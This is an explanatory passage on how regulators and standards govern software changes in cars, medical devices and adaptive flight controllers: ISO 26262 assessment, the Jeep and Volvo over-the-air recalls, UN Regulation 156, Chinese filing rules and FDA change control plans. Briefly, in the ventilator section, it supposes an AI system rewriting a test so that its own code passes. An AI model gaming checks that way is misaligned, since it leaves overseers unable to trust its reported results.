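At ASIL B, an engineer on the same team can sign the review of the safety case, and the standard does not require the assessment. At ASIL D, the assessor must not report to the manager responsible for releasing the new filter. This restriction is stricter than DO-178C's, even at level A. The hazard analysis needs an I3 reviewer at every ASIL, since a mistaken rating would weaken all the checks that follow.

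An assessor from "a different department" can still work for the same employer. Many companies hire an outside firm to assess ASIL D systems, but the standard does not require this. Boeing's ODA unit was also formally independent, but its members still came under pressure.

These grades do not fit an AI system, because they describe people with superiors, budgets and departments. A carmaker could have a second AI system examine the faster filter and give its findings to the assessor, but the standard as written would still require a person to make the assessment.

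Timing may cause more trouble than independence. According to 42how, a company must plan the assessment by the start of system-level development, carry it out step by step and finish it before release for production. That schedule is better suited to a car that takes years to develop than to an AI system that proposes an edit every week. The standard lets companies merge reviews and audits into the assessment for comparable variants of a product, which would save some work on a run of small changes.

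### From change request to release

Changes have their own procedure in ISO 26262. For the wheel-speed filter, it would run roughly as follows:

1. Somebody files a change request that identifies the current software version, describes the new α and gives the reason for it.
2. Engineers carry out a change impact analysis. Besides the anti-lock system, they would probably find that stability control, the speedometer and perhaps a tyre-pressure warning use wheel speed.
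3. Authorised people accept, reject or postpone the request. They typically include the project manager, the safety manager, quality staff and the developers concerned.
4. Engineers make the change, repeat the affected tests and revise the safety case.
5. Reviewers and the assessor complete the confirmation measures. The assessor recommends acceptance, conditional acceptance or rejection.
6. The person responsible for release signs a document that records the exact version and configuration.

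An AI system could file the request, draft the analysis and write the code. Whether the company must also evaluate the AI system as a software tool, using the standard's tool confidence levels, is a separate question. At ASIL D, the procedure produces at least two substantive signatures, one from the assessor and one from the person who releases the software, and these two people must not report to the same department.

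Brake software often comes from a supplier, so the standard also has requirements for dividing the work between customer and supplier. The supplier may understand the filter well but not know that the tyre-pressure warning uses the same signal. Step 2 therefore works only if the carmaker tells the supplier what else uses the signal, or does that part of the analysis itself.

None of the six steps involves a regulator. ISO describes its standards as voluntary, and its rules apply to companies that claim compliance. Those companies may still leave a requirement unmet if they have a rationale and have evaluated it as the standard prescribes. A government can require ISO 26262 or treat it as good evidence, but its authority to do so comes from its own law. ISO has marked the 2018 edition for revision.

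### The United States: certify first, recall later

American manufacturers certify their own cars to federal safety standards, which set performance tests for brakes and stability control. The standards don't specify how to filter wheel speed or require ISO 26262. A manufacturer needs no prior approval to install the faster filter on cars it has already sold. But it must not knowingly disable equipment that the standards require, and it must recall the cars if the update creates a safety defect.

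An October 2025 update to plug-in hybrid Jeep Wranglers is an example of this arrangement. FCA US, the North American subsidiary of Stellantis, sent it over the air on 10 October as an infotainment update, according to WardsAuto. Some of the cars then lost drive power. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025), filed with NHTSA, FCA US traced the fault to software in the telematics box, which connects the car to outside networks. Incomplete communication between this box and the hybrid control processor could make the processor reset, which could cut drive power without warning while the car was being driven.

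FCA US opened an investigation on 14 October. The same day, NHTSA called to say it had received more than 200 owner complaints, and the Canadian regulator reported seven more. By 15 October the company had found 111 customer-assistance records and 69 field reports, but knew of no accidents or injuries. Its Vehicle Regulations Committee decided on 16 October that a safety defect existed, and the company reported a recall of 24,238 cars the next day.

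The public record shows which committee declared the defect, but not who approved the update. FCA US listed itself as the maker of the telematics software, so it could not blame a supplier. It left the cause of the defect blank, and the form has no field for who signed the release.

By the time of the report, the company had stopped the power loss by changing what it called its "backend policy", but it was still working on a final remedy. In *New Safety Recall Advanced Communication* (2025), FCA US told dealers to stop selling the affected cars and warned them of penalties of up to $27,874 for each one delivered unrepaired. NHTSA's role by then was mostly administrative. In its letter of 22 October, *Loss of Drive Power from Over-The-Air Software Update* (2025), it asked for a description of the remedy and reminded the company to send eight quarterly progress reports and then three annual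 ones. As of May 2026, a copy of the recall entry, *Loss of drive power from over-the-air software update* (2025), still listed the final remedy as under development.

A Volvo case from earlier that year more closely resembles the brake filter. Volvo had recalled cars whose rear-view cameras could fail and sent owners a software fix over the air. NHTSA later traced a brake defect to that fix. The affected plug-in hybrids and electric cars have driving modes that use the electric motor to slow the car. If a driver coasted downhill in one of these modes for about a minute and a half without touching the brake pedal, pressing the pedal could then produce no brake pressure.

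Volvo received its first report of the symptom on 13 May 2025 but could not reproduce it until 11 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V392* (2025). It warned customers on 12 June and launched a recall with new software on 16 June. The company knew of three accidents, none causing injuries. The recall covered 11,469 cars in the United States, and about 1,000 still lacked the repair in mid-July.

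In both cases, the update broke a function that owners would not have connected with it. Jeep owners who accepted an infotainment update lost drive power, and Volvo owners who accepted a camera repair lost their brakes. Neither company published its impact analysis, so outsiders cannot tell whether the engineers missed the connection or saw it and tested it badly. A test drive would probably not have revealed the Volvo fault unless it included coasting downhill for 90 seconds.

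Self-certification allows quick repairs. FCA US had an interim fix in place within a week, without waiting for official approval. But self-certification also let the faulty update reach thousands of cars, and owners' complaints revealed the fault.

### Type approval and Regulation 156

The European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan and many other countries use type approval, in which a government authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer may sell it. For software updates, they apply UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156*, which entered into force on 22 January 2021. The EU has required it for new vehicle types since July 2022 and for all new cars since July 2024. The regulation covers updates that a workshop installs by cable as well as those sent over the air, as the software company itemis notes.

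The regulation requires two approvals, one for the vehicle type and one for the company's procedures, which form a software update management system. To get this system certified, the manufacturer documents it, signs a declaration of compliance and demonstrates to the authority that it works. The certificate lasts up to three years, according to Intecs Solutions (2021).

Under the management system, the manufacturer must be able to identify the cars an update is meant for and confirm that the new software suits their configuration. It must assess whether the update affects any system an authority has approved, adds or alters functions, or affects anything else the car needs to operate safely. It must record these assessments and inform owners. The car must reject tampered updates and, if an installation fails, return to the earlier version or enter a safe state. *Cyber Security and Software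 Updating*, guidance from Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency, names ISO 24089 as the closest matching standard.

Approved software also gets an identifier called an RXSWIN, short for "RX Software Identification Number". The X stands for the number of a UN regulation, which for a passenger car's brakes is 13-H. One RXSWIN can cover software in several controllers, and the manufacturer must always be able to show which versions it covers. Unlike an ordinary version number, which changes with every update, the RXSWIN changes only when an update alters characteristics covered by the approval. Wang, Liu and colleagues at the Chinese carmaker FAW propose managing the RXSWIN through the car's central gateway, which receives it and passes it to a screen in the car (*Optimization of Intelligent Connected Vehicle Software Upgrade Management System Based on R156*, 2024).

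Regulation 13-H requires an anti-lock system to use at least 75% of the available road grip. Suppose the brakes achieved 85% when the authority approved them and achieve 86% with the faster filter, and nothing else in the approved description changes. The manufacturer would record its assessment, keep the RXSWIN and release the update without outside approval. If the new filter changed how the system controlled the wheels, so that the approved description or test results no longer matched the car, the manufacturer would have to return to the authority. The authority could then extend the approval or require a new one, and the RXSWIN would change.

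Updating cars already on the road is more complicated, because the law on registered vehicles is separate from the law on type approval. Zastrow (2021), presenting for Stellantis, called on governments to harmonise national rules so that manufacturers could send approval-relevant updates to registered cars. In a paper listed on GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* page, the responsible UN task force interprets an amended version of the regulation as requiring an RXSWIN for every approval assessed during an update to registered vehicles, unless the manufacturer plans no software updates for that system. In May 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, the task force was still discussing how RXSWINs should apply to separately approved components.

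Regulation 156 would not necessarily have stopped the Jeep or Volvo update. It would have required each company to assess and record whether the update affected systems needed for safe driving. But the authority examines the procedure in advance and sees an individual update only if the company concludes that the approval is affected. An engineer who believed that the telematics software had nothing to do with drive power would have written "no effect", and the update would have gone out. The regulation makes such a mistake easier to trace afterwards, and an authority that found several could refuse to renew the certificate. Companies therefore have a reason to do the analysis properly, but the regulation does not provide an independent check of each brake update.

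### Automated driving and Chinese rules

UN rules on automated driving give the authority more to examine. Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires compliance with Regulation 156 and gives the system its own identifier, R157SWIN. The authority also audits the manufacturer's safety management, and the manufacturer must monitor the system in service and report critical incidents. UN negotiators have since drafted a broader regulation for automated driving systems, based on a safety case, an audited safety management system and in-service reporting. With a safety case on file, an authority can examine which part of the safety argument an update changes, which is a more thorough check than whether the car still passes its original tests.

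China requires companies to notify regulators about updates in advance. A joint notice from its industry ministry and its market regulator in February 2025 sorts over-the-air updates into four classes, which the law firm CMS sets out in CMS's *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission, Recall*:

| Type of update | What the manufacturer must do first |
|---|---|
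| Leaves the car's main technical parameters unchanged | File the update with the regulators |
| Changes the main technical parameters | Obtain a product change permit, then file |
| Concerns autonomous driving functions | Obtain a permit under the vehicle admission rules |
| Repairs a defect or carries out a recall | Follow the recall rules and stop making and selling the defective cars |

The car's user must also confirm an update before the manufacturer installs it. The faster filter would probably fall into the top row, because a filter coefficient is unlikely to count as a main technical parameter. The manufacturer could then file the update and proceed. If the filter were meant to fix defective brakes, the manufacturer would have to recall the cars. The regulators say they want to stop companies from hiding defects through quiet updates.

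The ministry's technical guidelines, *智能网联汽车产品准入、召回及软件在线升级管理与技术指南* (gov.cn), also require makers of cars with combined driver assistance to name the department and person responsible for safety. An investigator would then know whom to ask, which the American recall form does not ensure.

China has since added a mandatory standard for vehicle software updates, GB 44496-2024, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to SESEC's *New Mandatory Standards for Vehicle Cybersecurity, Software Updates, and Automated Driving Data*. *China Solicits Feedback on Draft Rules for Intelligent Connected Vehicle Control* (Ge, 2025) reported that a draft regulation of August 2025 would bar companies from sending any over-the-air update they had not filed.

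Filing an update does not mean that the regulator reviews it, and the number of filings may explain why. *两部门发文 加强智能网联汽车产品准入与召回管理* (李, 2025) reports figures from the state broadcaster showing that companies had filed 4,047 over-the-air update campaigns with China's market regulator by the end of 2024. These campaigns delivered 486 million updates to cars, an average of about 120,000 per campaign. In 2024, carmakers also used over-the-air updates for 19 recalls covering 4.07 million cars, more than a third of all the cars recalled in China that year. A regulator can screen a few thousand filings for suspicious ones, but it would need a very large staff to repeat the engineering behind each one.

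### Learned components and learning on the road

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions and does not address a system's nominal performance. It was not written for a component that works as built but still gives a wrong answer. For example, a neural network that estimates wheel speed might misread an unusual vibration on a gravel road even though its hardware and code have no fault.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) addresses such errors, known there as output insufficiencies. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish with less agreement than a full standard needs. It concentrates on machine learning and describes properties of AI systems that developers can use to build a safety argument. For a learned wheel-speed filter, the developers would have to argue that their data covered gravel, snow and worn tyres, and that the errors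 left after testing were acceptable. ISO says the specification gives no specific guidance on software tools that use AI, so it offers little help with an AI system that edits ordinary brake code.

ISO's scope statement for the specification neither permits nor forbids a model that keeps learning in the customer's car. According to All About Industries, the specification's requirements for changes after sale are continuous safety monitoring, including collecting road data, detecting anomalies and managing controlled over-the-air updates. This describes retraining, so someone can approve each new model before any car receives it. A company that wanted its brake controller to learn while driving would have to make most of the safety argument itself, and the specification could not give it legal permission.

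Regulation 156 also fits such a controller poorly. It defines a software update as a package that upgrades software to a new version, including a change to configuration parameters. A controller that adjusts its own α on the road receives no package, so the adjustment arguably does not count as an update. Nothing would prompt the manufacturer to assess the adjustment or change the RXSWIN, and the original approval would have to cover every value that α might take. If it did not, two cars with the same RXSWIN could brake differently, and an inspector could not tell from the identifier.

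## Medical devices: authorising changes before they are made

Many medical devices need FDA authorisation before they can be sold in the United States. The manufacturer must normally seek authorisation again before making a significant change to such a device, unless a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) already covers the change. With such a plan, the agency can authorise a software change before the code is written.

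### When a change needs a new submission

Manufacturers reach the American market by three main routes. Premarket approval is for the riskiest devices and requires a reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. Under the 510(k) route, which most infusion pumps take, the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to a "predicate", a device already legally on sale. The De Novo route is for low- or moderate-risk devices that have no predicate.

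The route also determines which later changes the manufacturer must submit to the FDA. For a 510(k) device, FDA regulations require a new notification before a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or a major change to its intended use. The threshold is lower after premarket approval, where any change that affects safety or effectiveness needs a supplementary application, with some exceptions.

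FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) explains how the 510(k) test applies to software. According to a summary of the draft by the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), a manufacturer would probably not need a new submission for a change that only strengthened cybersecurity or only returned the device to its last cleared specification. It probably would need one if the change could create or alter a hazardous situation, required a new risk control or affected how the device worked clinically.

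As in aviation, the length of an edit does not determine whether it crosses the threshold. The manufacturer makes the first judgement, and if it concludes that a change falls below the threshold, it records the change in its own files and installs it without asking the FDA.

### What section 515C changed

In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (Title 21 of the U.S. Code). The section lets a manufacturer change a device without a new submission if the change is consistent with an authorised predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The FDA may authorise a plan only if the device is safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a manufacturer cannot rely on future improvements to get a pump authorised. A 510(k) device must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate.

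The section also limits how far a series of planned changes can take devices from what the FDA has reviewed. Suppose the FDA cleared a pump in 2024 and the manufacturer then altered it twice under a plan. A company applying to sell a new pump in 2026 may use only the 2024 version as its predicate, the device with which it compares its own. Without this rule, the company could compare its pump with a version that already differed from anything the FDA had examined. The altered pump can serve as a predicate once the agency has cleared it in a later submission.

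Section 515C applies to every type of device, as FDA staff said in a January 2025 webinar. The agency calls a software function "AI-enabled" only if it implements an AI model, so a plain pressure filter does not become AI-enabled when an AI system edits it. Section 515C, the law on plans, still covers such an edit, but the FDA's guidance on plans for AI-enabled devices does not.

### The parts of a plan

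The FDA issued that guidance in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The FDA Group (2025), in *RA/QA News Roll*, a trade newsletter with no connection to the agency, reported that the update removed references to Biden-era AI policy. According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a summary by the lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025), the 2025 edition asks for the same three parts as the 2024 edition. The guidance is not binding, but it explains how the agency intends to apply a binding law.

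Suppose an infusion pump uses a small neural network to recognise a blocked line from the pressure signal. The manufacturer wants to retrain the network as it collects more data, so it writes a plan.

The first part, the description of modifications, lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance the changed device should reach. For the pump, one entry might be to halve false alarms in newborns without detecting real blockages any later. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the network, whether every pump will receive the same version, and whether people or software will make the change.

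The second part, the modification protocol, explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and install each change. The FDA asks for four components:

1. *Data management.* The manufacturer explains how it will collect and label new data, including how it will establish that a line really was blocked. It keeps the test data away from the developers and generally takes them from different hospitals than the training data.
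2. *Retraining.* It identifies the parts of the model that may change and what will trigger retraining, such as a set quantity of new data or a shift in the incoming signals.
3. *Performance evaluation.* It fixes the study design, statistical tests and acceptance criteria in advance. It compares each new version with both the original and the most recent one, as a precaution against gradual decline, and checks functions that were not supposed to change. If the software drives hardware, the tests should include the hardware.
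4. *Update procedures.* It describes how the new version will reach the pumps, what users will be told and how the company will monitor the pumps afterwards. It may also set criteria for returning to the earlier version.

The third part is the impact assessment, in which the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, considers how one change might affect another, and estimates the effect of making them all. For instance, a higher alarm threshold and a network that raises fewer false alarms might each be safe alone, but together they might take too long to detect a real blockage.

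A table then links each planned change to the test methods that support it. This serves some of the same purpose as traceability under DO-178C, which links requirements to lines of code.

DO-178C and ISO 26262 set rules on who may check whose work. The FDA's guidance on plans has no comparable grades of reviewer independence, but it is strict about keeping test data separate from training data. This suits learned components, because a network that has memorised its test cases will look excellent to even the most independent reviewer. The agency also asks manufacturers that reuse test data how they will stop their developers from learning too much about it. This matters more when an AI system can produce a new candidate every hour.

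If a new version fails an acceptance criterion, the manufacturer must normally record the failure and not install the version. It may repeat the test if it investigates and finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan, such as a broken test rig. The manufacturer makes that finding itself, so it could abuse the exception, but the record of the first failure should still be there for an inspector to read.

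### What a plan cannot cover

The FDA recommends that a plan contain only a limited number of changes, each specific enough for the manufacturer to verify and validate. Suitable changes include improvements in the device's measured performance, compatibility with new sources of the same kind of signal, and better performance for a particular group of patients within the original population. All changes must stay within the device's intended use, and the agency generally expects them to stay within its indications for use, which specify the patients and conditions the device is for.

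The guidance includes a hypothetical intensive-care monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, provided that sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original. After one round of retraining, the manufacturer finds that the model can also predict instability. The manufacturer wants to advertise this ability but needs a new submission to do so, because the plan has no method for testing predictions. The ability may well be good for patients, but the FDA has never examined the evidence for it or considered what a nurse should do with such a warning.

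In another example, software analyses photographs of skin lesions. The manufacturer may add smartphones whose cameras meet a specification in the plan, but it must go back to the agency before adding a thermal camera or releasing a version for patients to use themselves.

Changing the plan generally requires a new submission too, because a looser acceptance criterion could allow a version that the FDA would have refused. The agency intends to focus its review on what has changed, and a shorter form of 510(k) is sometimes available. Each plan has a title and version number, which the FDA cites in its authorisation letter, so the plan has its own baseline.

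If a manufacturer deviates from its plan, the FDA says the device would generally be "adulterated" and "misbranded", which makes it unlawful to put the device on the interstate market. The agency can respond with a seizure or an injunction. A pump could be adulterated in this legal sense even if it worked perfectly. A manufacturer may, however, skip a planned change or file an ordinary submission for it.

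### Who signs for each change

A plan divides the decisions between the agency and the company:

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Is the plan acceptable? | FDA, when it authorises the device |
| Does this change fall within the plan? | Manufacturer |
| Does the new version meet the acceptance criteria? | Manufacturer |
| May the new version go onto pumps in use? | Manufacturer, through its quality system |
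| May the plan itself change? | FDA, usually after a new submission |

To authorise a plan, the FDA must reach a conclusion about the device and every modification listed. If it cannot resolve problems with the plan, it may authorise the device once the manufacturer has withdrawn the plan. For each change made under an authorised plan, the manufacturer produces much the same evidence as it would otherwise have sent to the FDA, but keeps it on file. If the manufacturer later makes an unrelated submission, it should summarise these changes, but the FDA does not intend to review their adequacy again.

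An FDA reviewer may therefore never see the test results for a version that is treating patients. The safeguard is the quality system, the procedures a manufacturer uses to control design and production. FDA rules have long required manufacturers to review and approve design changes and record the approvals. The agency must refuse premarket approval if the manufacturer's production methods and controls don't comply with those rules. It can withhold a 510(k) clearance if the failure to comply is substantially likely to present a serious risk to health.

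The text of these rules changed on 2 February 2026, when the FDA replaced most of its own requirements with those of ISO 13485:2016, the international standard for device makers' quality systems. The FDA regards the two sets of requirements, taken as a whole, as substantially similar, so the change is likely to affect mainly the citations in plans. In the agency's revised cybersecurity guidance, for example, references to design controls moved from section 820.30 of the old regulation to clause 7.3 of the standard, according to Applus+ Laboratories' *FDA Guidance Update* (2026). DLA Piper (2026) lists subclause 7.3.7 for software validation. A manufacturer must still approve each change under its own procedures.

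The agency also adopted a new inspection process on the same date, according to an FDA notice. Inspections matter more under a plan than under the ordinary rule because they may be the only time the government looks at a particular change. By August 2025, the FDA's device centre had lost more than 20% of its staff since the start of the Trump administration, and its inspections office had lost 16%, according to a ProPublica analysis cited by the FDA Group. Plans save reviewers' time, which makes them attractive to a shrinking agency, but they also leave more for its inspectors to find.

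### Changes that software makes by itself

The guidance covers both manual changes, which involve some human action or decision, and automatic changes, which software makes without human involvement. In principle, a plan could therefore permit a device to keep learning in use, which EASA does not currently allow in certified aviation.

The FDA has promised only to consider such plans. It acknowledges that automatic changes add complexity, suggests that manufacturers limit what the software may change, and recommends that they talk to the agency before applying. According to Healthcare Dive, all AI-enabled devices on the market when the guidance first appeared in December 2024 were "locked", meaning that their algorithms could not adapt.

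A plan may also allow local changes, so that pumps in one hospital or attached to one patient run differently from the rest. The manufacturer must then explain which local conditions justify a change. It must also keep the labelling accurate for each version in use.

Automatic changes are hard to reconcile with a quality system in which somebody approves every design change. If a pump retrains its network overnight, nobody reads the test results before the new version is used in the morning. The manufacturer would have to approve the updating software and its limits instead, and each new version would go into use if it passed an automatic test. An engineer could review the results later and order a return to the previous version, but some patients might already have been treated using the new one.

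### A ventilator with a clinician in between

The FDA's example closest to a controller is software that recommends ventilator settings. These include the tidal volume, the amount of air in each breath, and the minute volume, the amount delivered each minute. At 500 millilitres a breath and 12 breaths a minute, the minute volume is 6 litres.

The manufacturer did not originally have enough data on patients with a particular condition. Its plan allows it to retrain the model for these patients at particular sites and limits how much the recommended settings may vary. In the first scenario, the manufacturer collects the data and tests the retrained model against patients' outcomes and adverse events, using criteria already in the plan. The model passes, and the manufacturer installs it at those sites without a new submission.

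In the second scenario, the company plans the same change but has to replace the reference standard in its protocol, which is the measure that developers treat as the right answer. It therefore needs a new submission. The retrained model might be just as good, but the FDA had agreed to judge it by the original standard. The same rule would apply to an AI system that rewrote a test so that its own code would pass.

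A healthcare provider enters the settings into the ventilator, so a person can check the changed model's recommendation before it affects the patient. If the software recommended a tidal volume of 1,500 millilitres for a small adult, a competent clinician would probably refuse it. This check is imperfect because a tired clinician may accept a plausible but wrong number, and it does little to catch errors that are too small to notice.

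An infusion pump's pressure filter has no such person downstream, because the pump acts on the filtered signal many times a second. None of the six examples in the guidance involves AI software that directly controls a treatment. One example does contain a closed loop, in which an ultrasound system adjusts its own imaging settings while the operator scans a shoulder, but a bad adjustment would probably produce a poor picture. The guidance does not exclude controllers, and the FDA encourages makers of life-sustaining and other high-risk devices to discuss their plans with it early.

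### Could a plan cover the pump's filter?

Suppose an infusion pump detects blockages from filtered line pressure, and an AI system proposes the faster filter, which cuts the delay from 20 milliseconds to 8. Pressure behind a blockage usually builds over seconds or minutes, so patients would gain almost nothing from the shorter delay, while the 55% increase in noise could matter a great deal.

If the noise follows a bell curve and, with the old filter, the alarm threshold is six standard deviations above normal pressure, about one reading in a billion would cross it by chance. At 1,000 readings a second, that is one every 12 days. With the new filter, the same threshold is only 3.9 standard deviations above normal pressure, so about one reading in 18,000 would cross it, or one every 18 seconds.

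A real pump would probably wait for several high readings in a row, which would make false alarms much rarer in both cases. The manufacturer could also restore the old false-alarm rate by moving the threshold 55% further from normal pressure, but the pump would then take longer to detect a real blockage. A false alarm can interrupt a drug that a patient needs, and nurses learn to ignore a pump that often gives false alarms. The change could therefore significantly affect safety, so the manufacturer would need a new 510(k) unless an authorised plan covered it.

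Since the filter contains no AI model, the relevant guidance would be the one on plans for devices in general, which the FDA (2024) issued as a draft in August of that year. Two of the four protocol components for AI would have little to do here, because nobody needs to train a filter with one coefficient. The manufacturer could draft its plan in three ways:

| Type of permission | What the plan would allow |
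|---|---|
| A named change | Set α to 1/9 after passing listed tests |
| A bounded class of changes | Set α anywhere from 1/25 to 1/8, if the delay, the false-alarm rate and the time to detect a blockage stay within stated limits |
| An open licence | Install any edit from an AI system that improves the pressure signal |

The named change is specific and easy to test, so it should qualify. But the company could often include such a simple change in the original device. A plan makes sense when the company knows what change it wants to make but does not yet have something it needs, such as data from a pressure sensor its supplier has not finished.

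A bounded class would be more useful with a coding agent, because the agent could search the permitted range and the manufacturer could install the best value that passed. The case for authorisation would be strong if the manufacturer had shown that its tests worked across the range, from a delay of 24 milliseconds at α = 1/25 to 7 milliseconds at α = 1/8. EASA reasons similarly about parameters that a developer has already verified across a range. The faster filter might still fail the false-alarm limit, and the manufacturer could not then relax the limit without returning to the FDA.

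The open licence would almost certainly fail. It doesn't specify any changes, so the FDA could not assess the risks of a change or decide whether the tests were adequate. It also leaves "improves" undefined, which matters because the faster filter reduces delay but increases noise.

Some plans would fall between the second and third types. A manufacturer might ask for permission to install any rewrite of the filter function that passed a fixed set of tests. Such a plan would limit the filter's measured behaviour but not its design. Suppose the AI system also added the line of code from the elevator example that discards any reading far from the previous one. The filter might pass every test in which pressure rose gradually, then ignore the sudden jump when somebody closed a clamp on the line. The FDA's emphasis on specific modifications suggests that it would want such a plan to describe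 the permitted design changes as well as the tests.

A plan also helps only with changes the company foresaw, whereas a coding agent is useful partly because it suggests changes nobody had thought of. A company could use a plan for routine tuning and file ordinary submissions for unexpected changes. Even routine changes would require some work at each release, including approval through the quality system, updated labelling and, for a new version, a new device identifier. Weekly releases would be possible in principle, but hospitals might not welcome them.

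### How many devices have a plan

Few manufacturers of AI-enabled devices have used the new route. In *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, a research letter in JAMA Health Forum, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) used FDA databases to identify 794 AI-enabled devices that the agency had authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of these (5.4%) had an authorised plan, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The FDA authorised the first plan in the third quarter of 2023.

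Dabek and colleagues call the low figure a possible "missed opportunity" to improve devices. They found that companies with different levels of experience had got plans authorised, and concluded that unidentified barriers remained. Cost is one plausible barrier, since a company has to design studies for changes it may never make. Some companies may also never have intended to retrain their models, so they had no use for a plan. The figure counts plans, not the changes made under them, so it does not show how much the plans have sped up improvements.

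The researchers also examined what was reported about each plan:

| Element | Share of plans reporting it |
|---|---|
| List of modifications | 90% |
| Modification protocol | 83% |
| How users will be notified | 74% |
| Impact assessment | 72% |
| All four | 72% |

More than a quarter of the plans had no reported impact assessment, although the FDA's guidance treats it as one of a plan's three basic parts. The plans may still have been complete when the agency authorised them, because public summaries are shorter than the files reviewers see and companies may leave out trade secrets. But a hospital deciding whether to accept a pump that will change over the next few years has to rely largely on public information.

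The FDA recommends that public summaries describe the planned changes, the test methods, the performance a new version must reach and how users will hear about it. Among the plans with a notification method, 70% used labelling or instructions for use, 33% messages in the device's interface, 30% direct correspondence and 18% release notes. Just over half used more than one method. The most common method may not be the most effective, because a nurse is more likely to see a message on a pump's screen than a revised manual.

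These figures cover all AI-enabled devices, including both software that reads medical images and equipment that acts on patients. A plan for software that sorts X-rays for a radiologist would be a weak precedent for one that allowed an insulin pump to change how it calculates doses. The pump's maker would have to show how each change affected the sensor, the pump and the patient's glucose together, because each dose alters the next reading.

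### The international principles

Other regulators are considering the same approach. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, through which national authorities try to align their rules, published *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026). Its five principles are that a plan should be focused and bounded, based on risk, supported by evidence, transparent to users, and managed over the product's whole life.

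The document uses the FDA's three-part structure, under slightly different names, but applies it to all medical device software, not only AI. This makes it more directly relevant to the pump's filter than the FDA's AI guidance. Under it, acceptance criteria should be quantitative, statistically sound, appropriate to the risk and clinically meaningful. A limit on the filter's delay would easily count as quantitative, but it would be clinically meaningful only if the manufacturer could explain what a few milliseconds meant for a patient.

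The IMDRF acknowledges that including a plan makes a submission harder to prepare and review, and that the extra work could delay a product's launch. It suggests that a manufacturer can avoid the delay by leaving the plan out of its first application and adding it when it first seeks permission for a change. By then, the manufacturer would also know more about how the device behaved in hospitals and could choose its planned changes better.

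The principles do not bind any government. Some authorities may not accept plans at all, and others may not allow changes specific to one hospital or patient. Some may let manufacturers make minor amendments to a plan without new authorisation, which the FDA generally does not allow. Countries also disagree about which changes need permission, and the EU's AI Act has its own provision for changes that a provider determines in advance. A pump maker with an authorised American plan could therefore approve the new filter itself and install it in Boston, but might still have to wait for a regulator's approval elsewhere. Until then, it would have to maintain two versions of the software, each with its own baseline.

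## Controllers that adapt while running: approving limits instead of versions

A change control plan can let a manufacturer release new versions of a device without asking the FDA about each one, but somebody can usually still test a version before a patient depends on it. A controller that adapts in service uses each new value within milliseconds of calculating it, so its approvers have to decide beforehand how it may change itself, by how much, and what takes over if a change goes wrong.

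### A simple adaptive law

Suppose the elevator computer multiplies the pilot's commanded pitch rate by a gain, and corrects that gain on every pass round its loop:

new gain = old gain + γ × error × command

The command is the pitch rate the pilot wants, and the error is the command minus the measured pitch rate. The constant γ (gamma) sets how fast the controller adapts. On a healthy aircraft, a gain of 1 produces exactly the commanded rate.

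Suppose damage halves the elevator's effect, so the aircraft's pitch rate is half the gain times the command. The pilot holds a command of 2 degrees per second, and γ is 0.1. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the aircraft responds fully between passes.

| Pass | Gain in use | Measured rate (degrees per second) | Error | New gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.200 |
| 2 | 1.200 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 1.360 |
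| 3 | 1.360 | 1.36 | 0.64 | 1.488 |

As the gain approaches 2, the damaged aircraft again responds as the pilot intends, even though no engineer specified what had broken or how badly.

The same rule fails if the pilot pulls harder. With a command of 8 degrees per second, the first error is 4 and the gain jumps to 4.2. The aircraft then pitches at 16.8 degrees per second, more than twice the commanded rate, and the next correction takes the gain to −2.84, which moves the elevator the wrong way. In this example, the rule settles only for commands below about 6.3 degrees per second, so judging whether γ = 0.1 is safe requires knowing how hard pilots will pull.

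Limiting the gain helps but does not eliminate the instability. If the software keeps the gain between 0.5 and 2.5, the hard pull still makes the gain alternate between 2.5 and 0.9, and the pitch rate swings between 10 and 3.6 degrees per second. A narrower range would reduce the swing, but with an upper limit of 1.5, the damaged aircraft could never reach more than 75% of the commanded rate, which would defeat much of the controller's purpose.

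### Why approval cannot attach to each value

A gain stored as an ordinary 32-bit number has about 17 million possible values between 0.5 and 2. Seven adjustable numbers with only 100 settings each would have 100 trillion combinations. In their study for the FAA, Wilkinson and colleagues treat the set of possible values as infinite and conclude that no review, test or conventional analysis can show that the software meets its requirements at every value.

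The FAA's roadmap contrasts such "learning AI" with "learned AI", which developers train and then freeze. An approver can sign off on one version of a frozen model, but for a controller that keeps learning, the approver has to sign off on the adaptation rule, the permitted range and the fallback.

Wilkinson and colleagues worked out what this would mean under DO-178C for one kind of flight controller. It holds its normal settings until a pilot's command or a detected failure triggers the use of updated ones. They went through the standard's objectives and found that many became harder to meet:

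| What DO-178C calls for | Difficulty with the adaptive controller | Evidence the study proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Traceability from requirements to code, with no unintended functions | Behaviour varies with operating history | Proof that the code preserves the stability established for the whole system |
| Tests with known expected results | The right result depends on the learned values | Expected results calculated from a mathematical model |
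| Tests of normal and abnormal inputs | Each input can occur with any learned values | Formal analysis and large numbers of simulated runs |
| Tests that exercise the code's structure | Running every line does not try every learned value | Partly formal proof, but no adequate measure of coverage exists |
| Known worst-case use of memory and processor time | Learning makes the worst case harder to find | Limits on computing resources, with monitors to enforce them |

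Other objectives, such as following coding standards and keeping software partitions separate, were possibly no harder to meet than usual. The researchers ran out of resources before finishing the analysis, so these findings are provisional.

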